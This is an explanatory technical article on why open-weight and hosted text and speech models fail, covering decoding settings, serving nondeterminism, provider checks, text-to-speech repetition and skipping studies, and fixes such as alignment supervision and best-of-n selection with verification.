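# Failure modes of open-weight text and audio models compared with hosted services

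## Open weights, hosted services and random failures

Models that generate text, speech, music or transcripts are available as open weights or as hosted services. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (its weights) others can download and run, whatever the licence and whether or not the developers published the training data. A hosted service lets people use a model over a network while a provider controls the weights, the settings and the surrounding software. Both sometimes fail unpredictably. For example, a speech model may skip a line, a language model may repeat a sentence until it hits a length limit, or a transcription model may add words that nobody spoke. Someone who runs downloaded weights sees every one of these failures. People often claim that hosted services fail in the same ways but hide it by checking outputs and retrying before the user notices. Testing this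 claim requires knowing what happens between a request and an answer.

A model can be both open and hosted, because a company can host an open model. Together AI, for example, sells access to open models. Its help page *Where can I locate the default parameter values for a specific model?* refers customers to a settings file that comes with the weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. For Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, that file sets a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9, which both control how the software picks words.

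### A request to downloaded weights

gpt-oss-20b is the smaller of two open-weight language models that OpenAI released in August 2025. When someone runs it on their own computer, the software first puts their question into a template, a fixed layout with markers that separate the instructions from the user's turn. OpenAI trained both models on its own layout, harmony, and warns developers in the *gpt-oss* repository not to use any other. A tokenizer then cuts the text into tokens, which average about four characters in English, and the model scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position.

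Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why the same request can produce different results, describe the rest as a loop. The software converts the scores into probabilities, picks one token, appends it to the text so far and runs the model again. The loop ends at a stop token or a length limit. A decoder then turns the tokens back into readable text. ("Decoding settings", confusingly, are the rules for picking tokens in the loop, not for this last step.)

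A vocabulary of three tokens is enough to show the picking. Say the model has produced "The parcel arrived on" and the candidates are "Monday" with a score of 2, "Tuesday" with 1, and a second, faulty "on" with 0. The probability of token $i$ with score $z_i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. A low temperature concentrates probability on the top candidate and a high one spreads it out:

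| Temperature | "Monday" | "Tuesday" | second "on" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |

The software chooses by drawing a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, a draw below 0.665 gives "Monday", a draw from 0.665 up to 0.910 gives "Tuesday", and anything higher gives "on on". A draw of 0.95 therefore produces the fault, but at temperature 0.5 the same draw gives "Tuesday". A number called the seed fixes the whole series of draws, so using the same seed with the same scores and settings reproduces the same text, including any fault.

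Other decoding settings act on the same three numbers. Top-p sampling keeps only the most probable tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold. At temperature 1 and a top-p of 0.9, "Monday" and "Tuesday" already add up to 0.910, so top-p sampling drops the second "on". A repetition penalty lowers the score of any token that has already appeared. In the version in OpenAI's *Advanced usage* guide, the software subtracts one amount for each earlier occurrence and a second amount, once, if the token has appeared at all. With both amounts at 0.5, the score of the second "on" falls from 0 to −1 and its probability from 9.0% to 3.5%. Much repetition is correct, and OpenAI warns that strong penalties can noticeably degrade the text.

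A stray token matters mainly because the generation loop never removes it, so every later probability depends on a text that now contains "on on". Often the model recovers and the reader sees only a typo, but sometimes the repetition makes more repetition likely. Longer outputs are also more likely to contain a bad token. If each step had an independent 0.1% risk of producing one, a 1,000-token output would contain at least one 63% of the time. Real steps are not independent, so that figure is only a rough guide.

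Greedy decoding avoids random sampling by always taking the highest-scoring token, but it can still fail. Hydari and Iqbal note that it can itself cause repetitive output.

Many text-to-speech models apply the same method to sound. A codec, a program that compresses audio, represents a recording as a sequence of codes from a fixed vocabulary, and these codes serve as audio tokens. The model takes the text to be read and the audio tokens so far and scores the candidates for the next token, and the software picks one. At the end, the codec's decoder turns the sequence into a waveform. *Repetition, Not Length* (Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues, 2026) tested several speech models of this type, including the Llasa family, which adapts the Llama language model to audio tokens. A wrong pick might produce a repeated syllable or an early stop, which a listener can't skim past as a reader can with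 a typo. Some speech models instead generate all the audio in parallel.

### A request to a hosted service

A hosted request goes through the same loop, and the provider can add steps before, inside and after it. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* documents several. If input fails validation, the service returns an error code instead of an answer. Classifiers (smaller programs that judge content) can cut off an answer while it is being sent to the user, and Anthropic then marks the response with the stop reason "refusal". Developers can also set up a fallback that sends the refused request to another Claude model, so the end user never sees the refusal.

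In that documented case, a service swaps one outcome for another without the user seeing the switch. But the trigger is a possible policy violation, which wouldn't include a recipe that repeats its third step forty times.

Software around a model can also enforce a format. Guided decoding blocks any token that would break a required structure, such as a JSON schema, before the next token is drawn. If the format in the parcel example allowed only a weekday after "on", the remaining probabilities would be 0.731 for "Monday" and 0.269 for "Tuesday". This would prevent a doubled word, but the day could quite possibly be wrong. The alternative is to retry when an answer does not fit the structure. Anthropic's toolkit for building agents evidently does this, since it includes an error for reaching the limit of structured-output retries.

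Providers may also fix the decoding settings. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers' models, says in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that the model no longer supports temperature, top-p or top-k (a cap on the number of candidate tokens) and ignores any values developers send. OpenRouter gives the same notice for Claude Opus 4.7. A developer who suspects that sampling caused a failure can't test this by lowering the temperature with either model.

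Seeds also make outputs less reproducible in hosted services than with open weights. OpenAI promises only "(mostly) deterministic" outputs for requests with the same seed and settings, and returns a fingerprint that changes when OpenAI alters its configuration. Microsoft documents the same seed and fingerprint for its own service, but warns that responses can vary even when both match. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user reports that OpenAI has marked the seed as deprecated in one interface and left it out of another.

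Part of the reason is the serving stack, the software and hardware that turn weights and a request into output. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of a score. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size can change that order. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the company Thinking Machines Lab as saying that nearly all hosted language models give varying outputs mainly because load, and therefore batch size, varies. When two tokens nearly tie, the last digits determine which is chosen, and everything after that token can differ even under greedy decoding. People who run their own weights can control the batch, but rounding still affects their results. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured how far greedy decoding's accuracy shifts across 12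 runtime configurations.

Sometimes a hosted service returns no output. Anthropic's *Release Notes* list one error code for customers who exceed their rate limit and another for overload. These errors are obvious to the user, but they are not faulty outputs.

Someone who runs only the weights has to build these layers themselves. OpenAI warns in its gpt-oss model card that developers may need extra safeguards to match the safety protections around its hosted models. The documented layers handle policy, format and load. A provider might also check for loops, skipped lines or invented words, but documents about policy classifiers are not evidence that it does.

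### Three kinds of failure

Let $p(x)$ be the probability that one generation from the input $x$ fails, with the weights, settings and serving stack held fixed. A failure is random when $p(x)$ is strictly between 0 and 1, so that some generations from that input fail and others don't. When $p(x) = 1$, every generation from that input fails, and changing the seed doesn't help.

Random failures can be more likely with some inputs than with others. *GEPARD* (2026), a paper on a speech model of that name for live conversation, reports a stress test with two voices and about 80 runs at each input length. Inputs of six text tokens or fewer failed in 60 to 96% of runs. The failure rate was about 31% at eight tokens, where no single run was predictable, and 18.8% at twelve, then dropped to 5.0% at thirteen. The paper describes an all-or-nothing defect, in which a run either settles into proper speech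 or doesn't.

Other failures barely depend on random sampling. Borodin and colleagues had models read aloud sentences that repeat a word many times and sentences of equal length without such repeats. For Qwen3-TTS-0.6B, the share of exactly correct readings was 75.0 percentage points lower for the repetitive sentences under sampling and 72.2 points lower under greedy decoding. Greedy decoding doesn't sample randomly, so an unlucky sample can't explain the gap.

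An average failure rate doesn't show whether failures are random or tied to particular inputs. A model that fails 5% of the time on a test set may have a 5% chance of failing on each input, or it may always fail on the same 5% of inputs. A retry will usually fix a random failure but never one tied to the input, so a tester has to run each input with several seeds to tell which it is.

Faults in the infrastructure that runs a model can look random from outside. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three that overlapped in August and September of that year. The first sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers with the wrong configuration, affecting 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. The second occasionally gave high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English answer might contain Thai or Chinese characters. The third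 was a compiler bug that sometimes caused the step that finds the most probable tokens to drop the top one. With these faults, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

None of these faults involved a change to the weights. Clustering can reveal an infrastructure fault. These faults began on particular dates and affected particular hardware, and an affected user's follow-up requests tended to reach the same wrong server, whereas random failures scatter across users and days. The episode is also evidence against the strong form of the hiding claim, because stray Thai in an English answer is among the easiest faults to detect and it still reached users. Anthropic's usual safeguards were benchmarks, spot checks and trial deployments to small groups, which test a release rather than each answer.

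### Two failure rates and four differences

The single-attempt failure rate is the share of generations that fail before any checking, selection or retry. The visible failure rate is the share of outputs delivered to the user that are faulty. When open weights are run on their own, the two rates are equal. Checks and retries can lower the visible rate, and how much depends on the quality of the check and the number of attempts. Outsiders normally observe only the visible rate of a hosted service, so a low figure could mean a reliable model or a good filter. Refusals and error codes need a separate count, because a service that withholds doubtful outputs lowers its visible failure rate without improving any answer.

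When a downloaded model loops and a hosted one doesn't, a filter is one of four possible explanations. The simplest is that they are different models. The hosted one may be larger or have had more post-training, the later stage that shapes a model's behaviour, for example on human preferences. It may therefore fail less often on a single attempt, without the service hiding any failures.

Decoding settings may differ even when the weights match. In *Update generation_config.json*, Hugging Face user chriswritescode proposed a change to an open model's settings file and called it necessary to stop looping under SGLang, a program for serving models. This is one user's diagnosis, without measurements, but the mechanism is plausible. If the serving program ignores the recommended temperature or top-p, it samples tokens with different probabilities than the developers intended.

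The serving stack can also differ because of a wrong template, lower numerical precision or a faulty parser (the code that extracts the answer or a command from the raw output). Comparing the same open weights across several hosts, as with Kimi K2 and gpt-oss, isolates these technical differences from differences in weights.

Only the fourth difference, checks around the model, counts as hiding in the claim's sense. To isolate it, a tester would need to compare the same weights, settings and serving stack with the checks on and off. Outsiders can't make that comparison for OpenAI's models, because OpenAI does not serve gpt-oss through its own API or ChatGPT, and most of the models it does serve there can't be downloaded.

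## Open text-to-speech models that miscount and loop

Speech synthesis is useful for studying generation failures because the input text fixes which words should be spoken and in what order, so anyone with the text can count the errors. Open speech models built on language models still skip words, say them twice or trail off into babble. In the most informative test of this, published in September 2026, Borodin and colleagues gave six open models sentences that repeat one word six or more times. The models produced the right number of repetitions in fewer than one attempt in five.

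### From text to audio tokens

Besides the text and the audio tokens so far, each prediction in such a model depends on a short sample of the voice to imitate. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Calibrated Contrastive Decoding for Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based Text-to-Speech*, write the probability of a complete output in a form that simplifies to

$$p(x \mid a, T) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, a, T)$$

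where $x_i$ is the $i$-th audio token, $x_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before it, $a$ is the voice sample and $T$ is the text. The text influences every factor, but no factor counts words or rules out saying one twice. If training went well, an output that skips a line is less probable than a faithful one, and that is the only protection.

The model also has to keep its place in the text. *Improving Robustness of LLM-based Speech Synthesis by Learning Monotonic Alignment* (Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues, 2024) describes T5-TTS, an NVIDIA speech model that takes 86 steps to generate one second of audio. A word lasting a quarter of a second takes about 20 steps, after which the model has to move on to the next. It keeps its place through attention, which weighs different parts of the input at each step. During training, some parts of the attention mechanism come to give most weight to the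 word being spoken. This alignment is a by-product of learning to predict the next token, and nothing forces it to be monotonic, or to move only forwards. The model repeats a word if the alignment slips back and skips one if it jumps ahead. These errors are more likely when the text itself repeats a word, presumably because several positions then look alike.

The recording ends when the software generates a stop token, so it can end too early or run on. Many older speech systems avoid both problems by predicting the duration of each sound before generating any audio.

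A wrong audio token is easy to pick, because several candidates often have similar probabilities and some of them continue the speech fluently with the wrong words. To see how an error begins, Liu and colleagues ran CosyVoice 2, an open speech model, with its text and again with the text removed. For each token that the software picked, they calculated

$$G = \log p_E - \log p_A$$

where $p_E$ is the token's probability with the text and $p_A$ its probability without it. A high $G$ means that the text strongly favoured that token. Just before the first error in a faulty recording, $G$ averaged 1.007, against 1.244 just before the preceding correct character. Over whole stretches of faulty speech it averaged 1.130, slightly above the 1.095 for correct speech. The text's influence thus seems to dip as an error begins and then to recover without repairing it, probably because each new token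 also has to follow audio that has already gone wrong. The dip is modest and the timestamps are approximate, so this is a correlation and not a demonstrated cause.

### Kinds of speech hallucination

A speech hallucination is speech that the input text does not support. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based TTS Models via Distribution Alignment Using GFlowNets*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) checked faulty CosyVoice 2 recordings by hand and sorted them into five types. They also measured the model's uncertainty, meaning how widely it spread probability over candidate tokens.

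| Type | What a listener hears | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong sounds | Mispronounced or incorrect characters | Clearly raised |
| Repetition and deletion | Extra or missing copies, mostly in repetitive text | Raised in some cases, low in others |
| Collapse partway through | Incoherent speech from some point onwards | High throughout the collapse |
| Content divergence | Fluent, related speech that departs from the text | Fairly high |
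| Prosody errors | Misplaced pauses or needless silences | No consistent pattern |

Across 200 difficult sentences, the model's average uncertainty had a correlation of 0.64 with the character error rate, which is like the word error rate but counts characters instead of words. A developer could therefore use the token probabilities to flag many bad recordings without transcribing them. But this would miss repetitions that the model produces with high confidence.

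### Separating repetition from length

A model that fails on repeated phrases may just be bad at long texts, because repetition also adds length. Borodin and colleagues separated the two causes with pairs of sentences. One sentence might be "The dog was very big and it ran across the field", with "very" appearing up to 32 times in a row. Its control has the same number of words but replaces the copies of "very" with "quite", "really", "truly" and five other words in rotation, so that no word follows itself. If length were the problem, the model would fail equally often on both.

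The study tested six checkpoints (saved sets of trained weights) from three architectures: Llasa in three sizes, Qwen3-TTS in two, and XTTS-v2. Each model read every sentence with three seeds and the decoding settings its developers ship. A reading counted as exactly right if the repeated word, or the series of replacement words, was spoken the requested number of times.

With fewer than six repetitions, the models read both kinds of sentence about equally well. With six or more, they read 94.3% of control sentences exactly right on a single attempt, compared with 18.2% of repeated ones. The table gives the results at six or more repetitions, with three models that Borodin and colleagues tested outside the main group.

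| Model | Gap in points | Control, exactly right | Repeated, exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS-0.6B | 92.2 | 100.0% | 7.8% |
| Llasa-8B | 81.4 | 93.2% | 11.8% |
| Llasa-1B | 78.1 | 91.5% | 13.3% |
| Llasa-3B | 77.2 | 94.1% | 16.9% |
| XTTS-v2 | 71.1 | 87.8% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3-TTS-1.7B | 60.0 | 98.9% | 38.9% |
| Main group, pooled | 76.1 | 94.3% | 18.2% |
| CosyVoice 2 | 64.4 | 93.3% | 28.9% |
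| F5-TTS | 60.0 | 85.6% | 25.6% |
| VITS | −6.7 | 58.9% | 65.6% |

Larger models don't reliably fix the problem. The larger Qwen3-TTS did much better than the smaller one, but the largest Llasa did worst in its family. Stopping early was more common than looping. At eight or more repetitions, 51.3% of the recordings of repeated text broke off or undercounted and 36.3% looped or overcounted, before any exclusions. Very long requests even lowered the count. Four checkpoints produced a median of 25 copies when asked for 48, but 17 when asked for 128, while their controls rose from 46 words to 66.5.

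Few people need a model to repeat one word a dozen times, but the failure also occurs when several words repeat in a cycle. Readings were exactly right 10.4% of the time for a single repeated word, 47.9% for two alternating words, 73.6% for a cycle of four and 93.1% for a cycle of eight. Putting commas, full stops or the word "and" between the copies barely improved accuracy.

Two separate language models rated the control as the less probable sentence in 87% and 100% of the pairs, so the gap is unlikely to arise simply because a row of identical words is strange text. A more serious concern is that Borodin and colleagues excluded about a quarter of the recordings, mainly because their speech recogniser couldn't transcribe one group of sentences or because a recording hit their length limit. With every recording restored, the gap is still 61.7 points, and it stayed between 34.4 and 86.4 points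 under many combinations of analysis choices. The study can't rule out that models fail on repetition because their training data contained little of it, and its Spanish version produced speech too poor to score.

Borodin and colleagues left CosyVoice 2 out of their analysis to test whether results from the other models could predict its gap. They predicted 65.3 points and measured 64.4. The close match is partly luck, since the 95% interval around the prediction ran from 5.9 to 93.3. The more solid result is that a large gap appeared in a fourth architecture, the one they had thought most likely to avoid it because its training supervised the alignment between text and speech.

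### How much of the failure is chance

Greedy decoding had little effect on Qwen3-TTS-0.6B, which read 11.1% of the repeated sentences exactly right, compared with 8.3% under random sampling. On a fixed serving stack, greedy decoding should give the same recording every time, so the other 88.9% would fail on every attempt. Much of the failure therefore depends on the input rather than on random sampling. Borodin and colleagues tried greedy decoding only on this checkpoint, and chance could matter more in the others.

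With sampling, retrying can still produce a correct reading, because a few attempts succeed. If each attempt had an independent 18.2% chance of being right, at least one of three attempts would be correct 45% of the time. At 32 repetitions, where 6.8% of readings were right, this would happen 19% of the time. Both figures are overestimates, because the averages mix easier sentences with ones that almost never succeed.

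Repetition penalties made little difference either. Llasa ships with none, Qwen3-TTS with a mild one and XTTS-v2 with a strong one, and all three families fail. Raising the penalty in Qwen3-TTS-0.6B from 1.05 to 3 increased its score on repeated sentences from 7.8% to 16.7%, but lowered its score on control sentences from 100% to 83.3%. Switching off the penalty in XTTS-v2 cut its control score to 30.9%, so the model needs the penalty for ordinary speech, but it still miscounts repetitions with the penalty on.

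Borodin and colleagues tested only publicly released checkpoints, so their study gives no failure rate for hosted voices. Retrying alone would let a hosted service hide few failures like those they found, and each extra attempt would add delay and cost. If a hosted voice reads twelve copies of "very" correctly, a better model or different text preparation seems a likelier reason than a hidden retry.

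### Models that generate all the audio at once

Token-by-token generation does not fully explain these failures, because F5-TTS fails too, and it estimates one total duration for the recording and then refines the whole of it in parallel. It scored 60.0 points lower on repeated sentences than on controls. VITS, an older parallel model, did slightly better on repeated sentences than on controls. However, it got only 58.9% of the controls exactly right, far fewer than the other models, so it would be a poor general replacement.

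Borodin and colleagues suggest that the two models perform differently because they track repetitions differently. VITS predicts a duration for every unit of the input text, so twelve copies of a word automatically get twelve durations. F5-TTS needs an estimate of the total duration of the speech. When they tested the idea by giving F5-TTS a suitable total duration, its share of exactly correct readings rose from 43.3% to 76.7% at six and eight repetitions but stayed at 16.7% at twelve or more. Wrong duration estimates therefore explain much of the failure at six and eight repetitions, but none of it at twelve or more. The suggestion is based on two models, and they formed it after seeing the results.

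### A rejected explanation

Two members of the team had earlier helped propose that looping comes from contraction. Each repeat of a word gives the model nearly the same input, so its internal state, the numbers it computes at each step, might change less each time. The state at the fifteenth "very" would then be almost identical to the state at the sixteenth, leaving no way to determine from the state when to stop.

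This idea can be tested by measuring $q$, the largest factor by which one repetition can multiply a small difference between two states. If $q$ is below 1, differences shrink like $q^k$ over $k$ repetitions. With $q = 0.5$, only about a thousandth of a difference is left after ten. Borodin and colleagues measured $q$ on five checkpoints and found typical values between 21.0 and 347.7. It was above 1 for all 346 sentences, including controls. Small differences can therefore grow from one repetition to the next, so the explanation fails. An earlier estimator had put $q$ below 1 on the same data, but it measured the typical spread of the states, while the argument depends on the direction that stretches most.

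A simple linear predictor could partly recover the requested count from the model's internal states, with a median $R^2$ of 0.48 (1 would be perfect recovery), even though the recordings were wrong. Repetition slowed the model's internal progress, with the number of distinguishable states growing at 0.46 times the rate for controls. To find out whether the model loses the count or fails to use it, Borodin and colleagues copied count information from one run into another. The method failed a control test, because the same operation barely changed the output even for a property that the model clearly encodes. It is still unknown why a model that retains some record of the count miscounts.

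### Why Whisper did not do the counting

The study needed a speech recogniser to count words in more than two thousand recordings. The natural candidate was Whisper large-v3, OpenAI's open transcription model. Borodin and colleagues first tested it on audio they made by joining copies of a single clear utterance with short silences between them, so they knew the true count. In 60 of 108 trials with four or more copies, Whisper returned nothing. In the other 48, it found a median of a quarter of the copies. Whisper generates its transcript token by token, as a language model does, and tends to end the sentence instead of writing the same word again, so its errors resemble the failure the study was measuring.

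They chose a recogniser based on wav2vec2 instead. It scores the possible characters in each short slice of audio without using a language model to predict what comes next. In the same trials, it recovered a median of 100% of the copies. However, its step for merging repeated characters can also merge two identical neighbouring words. This bias could exaggerate the gap, but it can't have created it, since the same recogniser found no gap for VITS on the same sentences. Across four recognisers, including Whisper, the gap ranged from 65.1 to 76.7 points.

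Given the audit's findings, the English figures in both papers by Liu and colleagues could be wrong wherever the text is repetitive, because both papers use Whisper to score English speech. Their hardest test set is in Chinese, which they score with Paraformer, a recogniser that doesn't write its transcript token by token. A service that used Whisper to check its output could also reject a correct reading of repetitive text, or pass a loop because Whisper left out the extra copies.

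### Fixes through training and decoding

Developers have tried to lower the single-attempt failure rate by changing how they train the model and how the software picks tokens. The table gives character error rates on difficult texts. The rates for CosyVoice 2 and Llasa come from test-hard, a set of about 400 Chinese sentences with repetition, tongue twisters and similar difficulties.

| Fix | Model | Before | After |
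|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment supervision | T5-TTS | 9.03% | 3.92% |
| Repetition-aware sampling | CosyVoice 2 | 13.72% | 8.16% |
| GFlowNet training, plain sampling | CosyVoice 2 | 13.72% | 6.53% |
| GFlowNet training, repetition-aware sampling | CosyVoice 2 | 8.16% | 6.36% |
| Contrastive decoding | CosyVoice 2 | 8.10% | 6.91% |
| Contrastive decoding | Llasa | 26.26% | 14.27% |

Developers made these measurements on their own methods, except for repetition-aware sampling, which the GFlowNet team measured as a baseline. The measurements also provide little information about counting. A model that drops one of the twelve copies of "very" from the sentence about the dog reads the wrong number of copies, but its word error rate is only 4.5%, or one error in 22 words.

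Alignment supervision trains the model to keep its place in the text. Early in training, Neekhara and colleagues multiplied the attention scores by a pattern that favours moving through the text in step with the audio. They also added a training penalty for alignments that stray from a forward path. On 100 difficult texts, this cut missing characters from 4.19% to 1.82%. The model still got 9.22% of the words in those texts wrong, so the paper's results don't fully support NVIDIA's claim in its announcement, *Addressing Hallucinations in Speech Synthesis LLMs with the NVIDIA NeMo T5-TTS Model*, that T5-TTS "eliminates hallucinations such as repeated spoken words and skipped text".

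Other designs build the forward movement into the model. *VALL-E R* (2024) describes a form of attention that advances by at most one position per step, so it can neither skip nor repeat a unit of text. Such methods were made for models with a separate text encoder and don't fit the now popular design that handles text and audio in one sequence. Battenberg, Skerry-Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust and Unbounded Length Generalization in Autoregressive Transformer-Based Text-to-Speech*, present a Google DeepMind model that calculates a position in the text, lets it move only forwards and passes it to every later attention layer. They claim that this eliminates repeated and dropped words and that the model can read texts of practically any length after training on clips shorter than 9.6 seconds. The model speaks only in voices from its training data.

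Repetition-aware sampling doesn't change the model's weights. The software draws a token as usual, checks how often it appeared in the last ten steps, and, if that was too often, draws again from the full set of candidates. This helps with difficult text in general, as the table shows, but apparently not with counting. When Borodin and colleagues added their own version to Qwen3-TTS-0.6B, the share of exactly correct readings of repeated text fell from 7.9% to 5.7%. CosyVoice 2 uses the method by default, so its 28.9% in the paired test presumably already includes any benefit.

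Contrastive decoding, in the version by Liu and colleagues, uses the comparison between predictions with and without the text to change the choice of token. For the 25 most probable candidates, the new score is

$$S = \log p_E + \alpha\,(1 - C)\left[\log \frac{p_E}{p_A}\right]_+$$

The bracket counts only when it is positive, so the method promotes tokens that the text makes more likely and never directly penalises the others. $C$ is the total probability of these 25 candidates without the text, and $\alpha$, normally 1, sets the strength. Suppose a fluent but wrong token has a probability of 0.40 with the text and 0.50 without it, while the faithful token has 0.35 and 0.10 respectively. If $C$ is 0.6, the faithful token's weight rises by a factor of $3.5^{0.4}$, or about 1.65, to 0.58. This is higher than the wrong token's weight, which stays at 0.40.

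Twenty-five listeners preferred the results when the method was applied to CosyVoice 2, by 0.644 on a scale from −3 to 3. The method needs a second prediction at every step, and it shortened the recordings to 87% of their usual number of tokens. Lowering the temperature was less reliable. A temperature of 0.75 reduced errors on the difficult Chinese sentences but raised the English word error rate from 2.98% to 4.35%.

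GFlowNet training, by contrast, changes the weights. Liu and colleagues (2025) trained CosyVoice 2 to favour complete token sequences to which it already gave a high probability, using 1,000 samples and about seven hours on four graphics processors. Their headline figure, a cut in errors of more than 50%, is relative to plain sampling. The cut is about 22% relative to repetition-aware sampling, the model's default. The training can also reward recordings that end too soon. Because it favours sequences that were already probable, it seems unlikely to correct errors to which the model gives a high probability. Liu and colleagues say that it addresses only a subset of hallucinations.

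For its Magpie TTS models, NVIDIA describes a form of preference training called direct preference optimisation. It generates several recordings of each difficult text, scores them with a speech recogniser and a program that compares voices, and trains the model towards the better ones. NVIDIA says that this and a decoding method similar to contrastive decoding address hallucinations on repeated text, but its announcement, *Enhancing Multilingual Human-Like Speech and Voice Cloning with NVIDIA Riva TTS*, gives no before-and-after figures for either. If the training works as described, it lowers the failure rate of the weights, so a service running them would fail less often without having to hide failures. Ranking several recordings for each request is a separate technique that does not make the weights more reliable.

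## Tortoise and the choice among several attempts

Software can discard bad recordings before anyone hears them, whether it runs on a home computer or in a hosted service. Tortoise, an open text-to-speech system that James Betker built as an independent researcher, does this in normal use. *Better speech synthesis through scaling* (2023) describes how it generates many candidate readings of a text, scores how well each one matches the text and turns only the best into sound. Someone who runs Tortoise as intended therefore hears only a selection of what the model produces. A hosted service could use the same technique, called best-of-n selection, so that its users hear fewer failures than its model produces.

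### How Tortoise chooses

Betker took the idea from DALL-E, an OpenAI model that generates images from captions. DALL-E produced many images for each caption, and a separate model called CLIP picked the ones that matched the caption best.

Tortoise uses a language model to generate many audio-token sequences from the text and one or more clips of the voice to imitate. The model samples at a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p of 0.8, so the sequences differ. Another model, CLVP, then scores how well each sequence matches the text. The highest-scoring sequences go to a diffusion model, which refines noise into a spectrogram, a map of the sound's frequencies over time, in 64 steps. A final program converts the spectrogram into a waveform.

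CLVP scores tokens rather than finished audio, so Tortoise runs the slow diffusion step only on the winners. With 100 candidates and one winner, that step runs once instead of 100 times.

CLVP (Contrastive Language-Voice Pretrained) learned from recordings and their transcripts to score matching pairs above mismatched ones. In this kind of training, a mismatched pair usually joins a recording to an entirely different sentence, so CLVP is probably better at detecting babble than a single missing word. It trained on clips of up to 13 seconds, while the language model trained on clips of up to 27 seconds, and Betker recommended longer clips for later versions. His experiments can't show how many failures the selection removes, because they don't compare failure rates with and without CLVP, and one of his quality measures relies on CLVP.

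### Transcribing every attempt

A more direct check is to transcribe each recording and compare the transcript with the text. Anyone can add this check to an open model with free speech-recognition software. In *Reliable Neural-Codec Text-to-Speech by ASR Self-Verification and Distillation*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) tested it on four open speech models. They generated several recordings of each text, transcribed them with Whisper and kept the one with the lowest word error rate.

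A recording counted as a catastrophic failure if it had fewer than 25 audio tokens, if Whisper transcribed at most one word from it, or if its word error rate exceeded 50%. This standard is lenient, since a recording with a third of its words wrong still passes. A text counted as failed only if every attempt at it failed. The table shows the share of failed texts for ordinary audiobook sentences and for a hard set of long sentences, tongue twisters and some normal sentences.

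| Model and texts | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 3 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llasa-1B, hard | 26.9% | 15.4% | 3.8% |
| Llasa-1B, ordinary | 5.8% | 0% | 0% |
| CSM-1B, ordinary | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Orpheus-3B, ordinary | 0.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Llasa-3B, ordinary | 10.8% | 4.2% | 3.3% |

On the hard set, Llasa-1B had no failures with four attempts. But that set has only 26 texts, and its percentages correspond to 7, 4, 1 and 0 failed texts. Zero failures in 26 texts is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 11%, and zero in the 120 ordinary texts is compatible with a rate of up to 2.5%. The paper gives lower limits of 1.9% and 0.8%, but these treat several recordings of the same text as independent tests.

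Asaria and colleagues call their results an upper limit on what selection can achieve, because the check uses the correct text. That seems too cautious, since a speech service always has the text it is supposed to read. A better reason for caution is that the study used Whisper both to choose the recordings and to grade them.

The same team also trained Llasa-1B on its own selected recordings. This cut single-attempt failures on the hard texts from 19.9% to between 8.3% and 9.6%, depending on the training method, though the 19.9% was measured on a larger sample of recordings. The training made no difference on ordinary sentences, and the failure rate of Orpheus-3B rose from 0.8% to 3.3%. A provider could therefore use output checks to prepare training data and then run the improved model without them.

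### Searching during generation

Tortoise scores complete candidates. *Llasa* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses beam search with the Llasa models to score unfinished candidates and continue only the most promising. The search keeps a fixed number of partial recordings, called beams. It extends each beam by 25 tokens, or half a second of audio, in 16 different ways, then scores all the results and keeps the best. With 16 beams, it scores 256 continuations for every half-second.

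Ye and colleagues first scored the continuations by how closely they resembled the target voice. With the same amount of compute, beam search imitated the voice better than choosing among complete recordings, but it often got the words wrong, sometimes more often than plain sampling did. The team suspects that the surviving beams had become too similar, leaving no correct reading to choose at the end. They therefore limited beam search to the first two seconds and then chose among complete recordings, using Whisper to check the words.

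| Method | Llasa-1B, hard Chinese | Llasa-8B, hard Chinese | Llasa-8B, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 12.13% | 11.09% | 2.97% |
| Search for voice similarity | 11.30% | 10.59% | 1.84% |
| Search with Whisper check | 5.24% | 4.38% | 1.39% |

The smallest model with search made fewer than half as many errors as the largest without it. On the hard Chinese texts, similarity search alone helped little, so the improvement came almost entirely from checking the words. Splitting texts longer than 100 characters lowered the 8B model's error rate further, to 3.12%. Samples on the *Llasa* project page let listeners compare search budgets from 1 to 64.

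The English figures probably overstate the benefit. Whisper both chose the recordings and graded them, and it measured a lower error rate in the selected speech than in recordings of real people (2.14%). Selection must partly have favoured speech that Whisper transcribes easily. Search also reduced the 8B model's error rate from 2.29% to 1.49% in a separate English test graded by a different recogniser, HuBERT, so self-grading doesn't explain all of the improvement.

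### Repairing part of a recording

Discarding a long recording because of one bad word is wasteful. Suppose a recording has ten segments, each with an independent 5% chance of a fault. All ten are correct only 60% of the time, so even with a perfect check, the software must generate the whole recording 1.67 times on average. If it can replace single segments, it generates only about 5% more audio than a faultless model would.

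*Enhancing Stability and Fidelity for Zero-shot TTS with A Multi-Level Evaluator*, by Wang, Li and colleagues, describes Vox-Evaluator, a checker that compares a recording with its text, marks when each error starts and ends, and scores the overall sound quality. The software blanks out the marked stretch, with a small margin on each side, and a speech model regenerates it to fit the surrounding audio. The software does this at most twice, because a third round brought little further improvement.

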